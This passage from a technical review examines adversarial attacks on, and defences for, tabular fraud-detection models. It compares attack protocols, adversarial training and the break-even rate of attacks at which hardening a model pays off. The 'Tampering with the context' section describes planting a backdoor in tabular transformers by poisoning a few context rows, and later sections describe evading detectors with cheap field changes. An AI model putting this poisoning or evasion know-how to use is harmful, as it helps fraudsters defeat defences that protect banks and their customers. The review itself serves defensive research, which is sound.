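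Kumano shows that one transformer with enough layers, adversarially pretrained on many such tasks, can learn to apply the robust rule to tasks it has never seen. It needs only clean context rows, and its error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve under attack. An ordinarily pretrained transformer can't reach that level even with unlimited tasks and context. Under mild conditions, however, robust pretraining lowers clean accuracy even with unlimited data, and robust predictions need more context rows.

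Fine-tuning may also have done so little because it used only one dataset, while the theory requires many. But the proof covers only linear transformers, continuous features and attack budgets measured as a distance, so the result doesn't yet apply to categorical features such as email domains, which an attacker pays to change.

*Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2025) makes the pretraining of TabPFNv2 adversarial, but uses "robust" in a different sense. The adversary alters the generator of synthetic training tables, not the test rows. It changes settings such as the number of features or the share of categorical ones to find kinds of table on which TabPFNv2 does badly. Because no model does well on tables that are mostly noise, the adversary looks for a large gap between TabPFNv2's loss and the lowest loss among conventional models such as XGBoost. TabPFNv2 then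 trains on more tables of the kinds it finds.

Training TabPFNv2 on 90,000 extra tables, about 1% of the number in its original pretraining, raised its average normalised AUC from 0.748 to 0.817 on one benchmark and from 0.903 to 0.930 on another. These scores are for unaltered data, so they don't measure resistance to a fraudster. But a developer could use the training loop as a starting point for Kumano's kind of pretraining by also attacking the rows that the model has to classify in each synthetic table.

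### Tampering with the context

Anyone who can edit the context rows can also attack a defence that consists of them. Nassiri and colleagues planted a backdoor by giving 10 of 2,000 context rows an unusual value in certain features and the label "benign". Malicious traffic with the same unusual value then passed as benign 95.9% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% with TabICL. The models' accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed, even when the attacker altered far more rows. XGBoost was unaffected, but it had trained on clean rows, so the experiment doesn't show whether trees would resist the same poisoning in their training data.

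Less precise tampering did less harm. Relabelling 5% of the malicious context rows as benign left both models at least 99% accurate. Choosing context rows that were genuine and correctly labelled but close to the other class had no consistent effect, even when they made up a fifth of the context. Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of the context rows that were closest on average to all the others, which should do the most damage to a vote among neighbours. Accuracy fell by about three to four percentage points.

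Nassiri and colleagues suggest checking where context rows come from and whether their labels are right. A bank that uses adversarial in-context learning can't do this by comparing the context with its original records, because the defence has changed many of the rows. It would have to store a verified copy of the altered context to check against.

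## Checking that the gain is real and worth its price

Practitioners first have to check that a rise in robust accuracy is real, because it can also mean only that the test attack failed to find inputs that still fool the model. They then have to weigh a real gain against the extra mistakes that a hardened model usually makes on the many records nobody attacks, since those mistakes may outweigh it.

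### A test procedure

The table lists six tests in a sensible order, with the false gain that each one exposes.

| Test | False gain it exposes |
|---|---|
| Train two comparison models, one ordinary and one without the mutable features | A gain that deleting a few columns would also bring |
| Allow only valid records, and enforce the rules during the attack | Attacks that fail only because they produce impossible records |
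| Add a search attack that needs no gradient | A model that resists only the attack it trained on, or whose gradients mislead the attack |
| Raise the budget and the search time | A search that stopped too early |
| Count a record as lost if any of the attacks succeeds | A good average over attacks that hides a bad worst case |
| Report fraud caught and false alarms separately | A model that flags nearly everything |

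As a first test, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that a defence must be more robust than the ordinary model and more accurate than a model without the features an attacker can change. On the IEEE-CIS payments, their network trained against a $30 budget failed the accuracy requirement, because by their prices an attacker can change the device type, email domain and card for $20.30 in total. A network that resists such an attacker can hardly use those features, so the defender may as well delete them.

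### Enforcing the rules during the attack

In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues measured how much the second test matters. They attacked the same neural networks with CAPGD under three protocols:

- Protocol A ignores the rules.
- Protocol B runs the same attack, then filters out the altered records that break a rule.
- Protocol C enforces the rules at every step. Version C1 repairs the record after each step, and version C2 also freezes the fields that an attacker can't change.

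On the Lending Club loans, the repair recalculates the instalment. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov (simulated card payments), it sets the largest entry for each categorical feature to 1 and the rest to 0. The table gives the average number of altered records that were valid and changed the model's prediction.

| Data | A and B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
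| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

An attack on the loan network that keeps the instalment correct succeeds more than 2,800 times. An unconstrained attack with the same limit on each change has only about four successes left once invalid loans are filtered out. That count is low because the unconstrained attack is bad at producing valid loans, so it isn't evidence that the network is safe.

Filtering also distorts the robustness score. Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks fraudulent records above legitimate ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of fraud in the data. On IEEE-CIS, the network scored 0.433 on clean data, 0.075 under Protocol A and 0.433 under Protocol B. No attacked record survived the filter under Protocol B, so the program must have computed the "robust" score from the original records.

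The choice of protocol can change which model looks best. Under Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores, Protocol A ranked the neural network first on IEEE-CIS (0.109) and XGBoost last (0.037). Protocol B reversed the order, with XGBoost at 0.548 and the network at 0.432, almost the same as the network's clean score. A bank shouldn't choose a model from either ranking, because Protocol A counts impossible payments and Protocol B mostly measures clean performance. Zeng and colleagues ran Protocol C only with CAPGD, which can't attack XGBoost, so they have no ranking under an attack constrained by the data's rules.

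The AURORA tool from *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* offers constrained and unconstrained attacks, and gives less weight to altered records that are invalid or far from the original. But a record is either possible or impossible, so a partial weight is hard to interpret. The distance AURORA treats as plausible also lets an attacker switch every category in a record. For fraud data, discarding invalid records and limiting the attacker's spending would give a clearer result.

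### Search attacks and larger budgets

A gradient attack on XGBoost leaves the records unchanged, so the model keeps its clean score and appears perfectly robust. Zeng and colleagues treat such results as invalid. They test XGBoost with Square Attack and, in part, with HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions.

Testing with one gradient-free attack may not be enough. On a credit-card dataset, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump normally searches for the nearest record that changes the decision, with no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it may have made larger changes. The gap is still too large to ignore, and a defender who ran only Square Attack would have missed it.

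Gradient attacks can also miss weaknesses in neural networks. In gradient masking, the gradient stops pointing towards harmful changes although those changes still exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. It uses SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the model's outputs at nearby points. SPSA suits pixels better than categories, because an estimated slope is a poor guide to the effect of replacing one email domain with another.

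Graph search is a better check than PGD for categories. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso use a greedy version that makes one change at a time, always choosing the one that raises the model's score for the attacker's target class most per dollar. Against TabNet on IEEE-CIS, it succeeded more often than PGD with 100 or 1,000 steps, and its attacks cost less. They also compared it with a slower search that always finds the cheapest successful attack. The greedy attacks on TabNet cost only 3% more on average, but across all the models, a few cost more than 100 times the minimum. A record that survives greedy search is therefore probably, but not certainly, safe within the budget.

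Raising the attacker's budget tests the search. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack would succeed at least as often. In one variant of the graph search, however, the success rate fell from 55.6% with a $30 budget to 53.5% with no limit. Differences of about two points between models in such tests may therefore come from the search rather than the models.

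On images, a large enough budget should reduce accuracy to zero, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. A fraudster with unlimited money still can't edit the bank's own records, so accuracy on a table may level off well above zero. A defender can estimate that level by letting the attack set all the mutable fields freely. If there are only a few such fields, trying every combination gives the exact level.

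Averages over classes can also mislead. Yadav and colleagues report robust accuracy for each pair of classes as well as for the whole test set. Kernel machines beat ordinary neural networks by up to 40 points on tasks with many classes and by up to 70 points on individual pairs. Fraud detection has only two classes, but each needs its own figure because attackers alter only the fraudulent records.

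### The FraudBench defences

Zeng and colleagues compared defences under Protocol C2 for all but the credit-card data, for which they used Protocol A because its anonymised columns have no known rules. The table gives PR-AUC for neural networks. Input clipping limits values to within three standard deviations of the average.

| Data | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, input clipping |
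|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |
| Credit cards | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |

Adversarial training helped most on the loan data. The undefended model's score under attack, 0.105, is about as low as PR-AUC can go when a fifth of the loans are bad, so the attack almost completely reversed the model's ranking. The gains on IEEE-CIS (0.041) and Sparkov (0.076) are smaller, but both exceed the standard deviations across the three training runs. On the credit-card data, scores varied so much that the small drop means little.

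On the loans and on IEEE-CIS, the hardened network scored higher under attack than the ordinary network did on clean data. Adversarial training may have improved the ranking in general, but the test attack may also have failed. Zeng and colleagues tested these networks with CAPGD, the attack they trained on, at the same limit. Attacking the hardened loan network with a genetic or graph search would show how much of the gain is real.

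Clipping fails because the attack moves each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, which rarely pushes it past the clipping limit of three standard deviations. An ensemble of logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network did even worse on IEEE-CIS, scoring 0.030, which is lower than a random ranking would score.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

Tests need realistic attacks, but these may be too slow for training. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* whether a defender can train on fast, unrealistic attacks instead. Their slowest realistic attack, AIMED, edits a Windows malware file and runs it in an isolated system to check that it still works. It took 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD.

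They tried this in three fields. For text, the unrealistic attack swaps characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one, TextFooler, substitutes words of similar meaning. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack is PGD and the realistic one is FENCE, a gradient attack that keeps features consistent with the rules linking them. For malware, several unrealistic attacks change the feature table, and the realistic attack is AIMED. The results table shows accuracy under the realistic attack.

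| Data | No hardening (%) | Trained on unrealistic attack (%) | Trained on realistic attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware (PGD as the unrealistic attack) | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples protected text models partially, botnet detectors fully and malware detectors hardly at all. Quadrupling the number of these examples still left the text models less robust than those trained on TextFooler, and made no difference for malware.

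Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the changes that each pair of attacks makes. On the botnet data they examined, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, by contrast, PGD changed nearly every feature by a tiny amount, while AIMED made much larger changes and always altered the same 266 features, mostly imported functions. The average cosine similarity between the directions of the two attacks was at least 0.88 for botnets but only 0.39 for malware.

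Attacks with similar directions can still differ in how much training on them helps. The text attacks also had similarities of about 0.9, but training on swapped characters gave less than half the benefit of training on TextFooler. Word substitutions spread over a wider region of the model's internal representation than character swaps did.

Training on examples that obey the known rules doesn't guarantee a gain in robustness either. All the malware examples from MOEVA, a constrained genetic search, satisfied those rules, but training on them slightly lowered accuracy under the AIMED attack, to 75.8%. The examples were internally consistent but differed from those that a malware author's edits produce.

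The perfect botnet scores need further checking. FENCE is a gradient-based attack, and Simonetto and colleagues found botnet detectors that a gradient attack never fooled but a genetic search did. With an AUC of only 0.64, the Rbot detector separates botnet traffic from normal traffic poorly. It could catch every botnet connection only by flagging a lot of normal traffic, unless the test counted only the connections it had caught before the attack. False-alarm rates would settle the question, but the results don't include them.

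Cat-PGD's blends of categories are also unrealistic, yet training on them raised TabNet's accuracy against real altered payments on IEEE-CIS by more than 30 points. This fits the explanation, because Cat-PGD uses its allowed changes on the same fields as a real fraudster. A defender with a slow, realistic attack could run it on a few hundred records, train on examples from a faster attack, and check whether accuracy on those records improves. If it doesn't, generating more of the fast examples is unlikely to help.

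### Weighing an attack's cost against its profit

A fixed budget treats a $15 payment and a $2,000 payment alike, although no sensible fraudster would buy a $20 stolen card to make the smaller one. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso therefore define the utility of an attack as the attacker's gain minus the cost of the changes. If the attacker wants a profit of at least $\tau$, the budget for record $x$ is

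$$\varepsilon(x)=\max\big(0,\;g(x)-\tau\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the gain, here the amount of the payment. With their prices ($0.10 for a device type, $0.20 for an email domain and $20 for a card), the budgets work out as follows.

| Payment | Worthwhile changes if any profit will do | Worthwhile changes if the profit must be at least $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | Device and email | None |
| $60 | Device, email and card | Device and email |
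| $2,000 | Device, email and card | Device, email and card |

Utility-based training is ordinary adversarial training with these separate budgets, so it needs no extra attack steps. The model can keep using the card type for small payments, where an attacker would not profit from changing it, and learns to rely on it less for large ones.

On IEEE-CIS, attackers could profit from a network trained this way only if they accepted less than the $\tau$ it was trained for. On home loans, training against attackers who want a profit of at least a million dollars cut the success rate of attacks by 40% without affecting accuracy. These loans are large, and each successful attack on the undefended models cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

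Fixed-budget training was less dependable when the attacker cared about profit. It worked on IEEE-CIS but gave little protection on home loans, where a network trained with a $4,000 budget let attackers earn more than the undefended network did. However, earnings are measured as the average profit per successful attack, which can rise when a defence stops small frauds and misses large ones, even if total losses fall. Multiplying the average by the number of successful attacks would show whether the bank was worse off.

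Against attackers with a fixed budget, neither kind of training was consistently better. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso therefore recommend utility-based training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. It requires the defender to estimate the attacker's gain as well as the costs, and it assumes the attacker can't change that gain. When the researchers let fraudsters raise the payment amount, utility-based training still improved robustness, but models trained to be stricter were not always more robust.

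### How common attacks must be

Hardening pays only if attacks are common enough. Let $c_0$ and $r_0$ be the ordinary model's clean and robust accuracy, and $c_1$ and $r_1$ the hardened model's. If attackers alter a share $p$ of the cases, the ordinary model's accuracy is $(1-p)c_0+p\,r_0$ and the hardened model's is $(1-p)c_1+p\,r_1$. The two are equal at

$$p^*=\frac{c_0-c_1}{(c_0-c_1)+(r_1-r_0)}.$$

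We can calculate this rate from the accuracies that Kireev and colleagues published for trees with robust embeddings. On BAF, hardening lowers a random forest's clean accuracy from 72.3% to 65.8% and raises its robust accuracy from 42.8% to 65.8%. That is a loss of 6.5 points and a gain of 23.0, so the break-even rate is 6.5/(6.5 + 23.0), or 22%.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy gained (points) | Break-even attack rate (%) |
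|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, IEEE-CIS | 0.4 | 20.9 | 2 |
| Random forest, IEEE-CIS | 2.6 | 33.0 | 7 |
| Random forest, BAF | 6.5 | 23.0 | 22 |
| LightGBM, BAF | 6.0 | 18.3 | 25 |
| Random forest, Credit | 4.6 | 11.5 | 29 |
| LightGBM, Credit | 3.5 | 2.6 | 57 |
| CatBoost, Credit | 3.6 | 0.2 | 95 |

The break-even attack rate depends more on the data than on the model. On IEEE-CIS, hardening is worthwhile even if attacks are fairly rare, while on Credit, hardening CatBoost is worthwhile only under almost constant attack. That 95% break-even rate is very uncertain, because the 0.2-point gain behind it could easily be due to chance. If the true gain were 1.2 points, the rate would be 75%, and if it were zero, hardening would never be worthwhile.

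A better defence lowers the break-even rate. With embeddings from FT-Transformer instead of TabNet, LightGBM on BAF loses only 2.7 points of clean accuracy and gains 22.2 points of robust accuracy, so its break-even rate falls from 25% to 11%. A defender should also apply the same formula to the model without mutable features, since it may break even at a lower rate than either.

These rates are shares of fraud cases only, because Kireev and colleagues attack only fraud. They don't state which classes their accuracy covers, but it is probably an average over fraud and non-fraud. In that case, 22% of fraud cases is 11% of all records in their balanced test data, and a much smaller share of a bank's real traffic. If the accuracy covers only fraud, the rate is still a share of fraud cases, but the calculation leaves out false alarms.

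Averaging accuracy over both classes also understates the loss in fraud detection by half. The attack lowers the ordinary random forest's accuracy on IEEE-CIS by 35.6 points. All of that loss falls on the fraud cases, which make up half of the data, so the share of fraud that the forest catches must fall by 71 points.

The calculation treats a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad, on data that are half fraud. Only 3.5% of the original IEEE-CIS payments are fraudulent, which is about 28 honest payments for each fraudulent one. Equal costs on the balanced data therefore amount to assuming that, in the original data, a missed fraud costs about 28 times as much as a false alarm.

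Suppose the real ratio is 10. In the worst case for hardening, the random forest's whole loss of clean accuracy comes from false alarms. The 2.6-point loss then means that the hardened forest wrongly flags another 5.2% of honest payments, or about 50 per thousand payments. If attackers altered all 35 frauds, it would catch about 25 more than the ordinary forest, worth 250 false alarms. Hardening therefore breaks even when attackers alter 50/250, or 20%, of the frauds, instead of 7%. If the lost accuracy comes entirely from missed fraud, the break-even rate stays at 7% whatever the ratio.

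The formula also assumes that every attacker has exactly the budget used in the test, such as $10 on IEEE-CIS. Attackers with less money would do less damage to the ordinary model, which would raise the break-even rate, while those with more could get past the hardened model too.

The actual attack rate is the hardest number to find. A bank could estimate it from confirmed frauds by counting how often a blocked payment was retried soon afterwards with a new email domain, device or card. This would miss fraudsters whose first combination got past the model. The rate would also probably rise as fraudsters learned what an undefended model lets through, so a low figure today is weak evidence against hardening the model.

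### Evidence on financial losses

There is little direct evidence of what these attacks cost. Zeng and colleagues cite an industry estimate that card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, but that figure covers all card fraud and doesn't separate out losses from payments altered to fool a model.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, calculated how an attack changes the expected loss of a loan portfolio. The calculation multiplies each loan's size by the share lost on default and by the model's predicted probability of default. A PGD attack on a small neural network raised the expected loss by 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units. The attack changes the predictions but not who defaults, so the 5% is an error in the bank's forecast and not money lost.

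The forecast would probably move the other way in a real attack. Baviskar's attack pushes every prediction towards being wrong, so it makes good borrowers look risky and bad ones look safe. Real applicants all want to look safe, so they would lower the predicted loss while the actual loss rose, and the bank might set aside too little capital.

Adversarial training barely improved the model's ranking of borrowers. It raised AUC under attack from 0.658 to 0.666 and clean AUC from 0.735 to 0.743, so the attack still lowered AUC by 0.077. It did make the predicted probabilities under attack more accurate, cutting their average error from about 8 percentage points to 3.

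A bank could get a more useful figure from its own records. It could run a search attack on past frauds against both the ordinary and the hardened model, then add up the amounts that get past each. Subtracting what the fraudsters would have spent gives their profit. The bank's loss is the full amount that gets through plus the cost of false alarms, and comparing this loss for the two models would show how much money the defence saves, if any.
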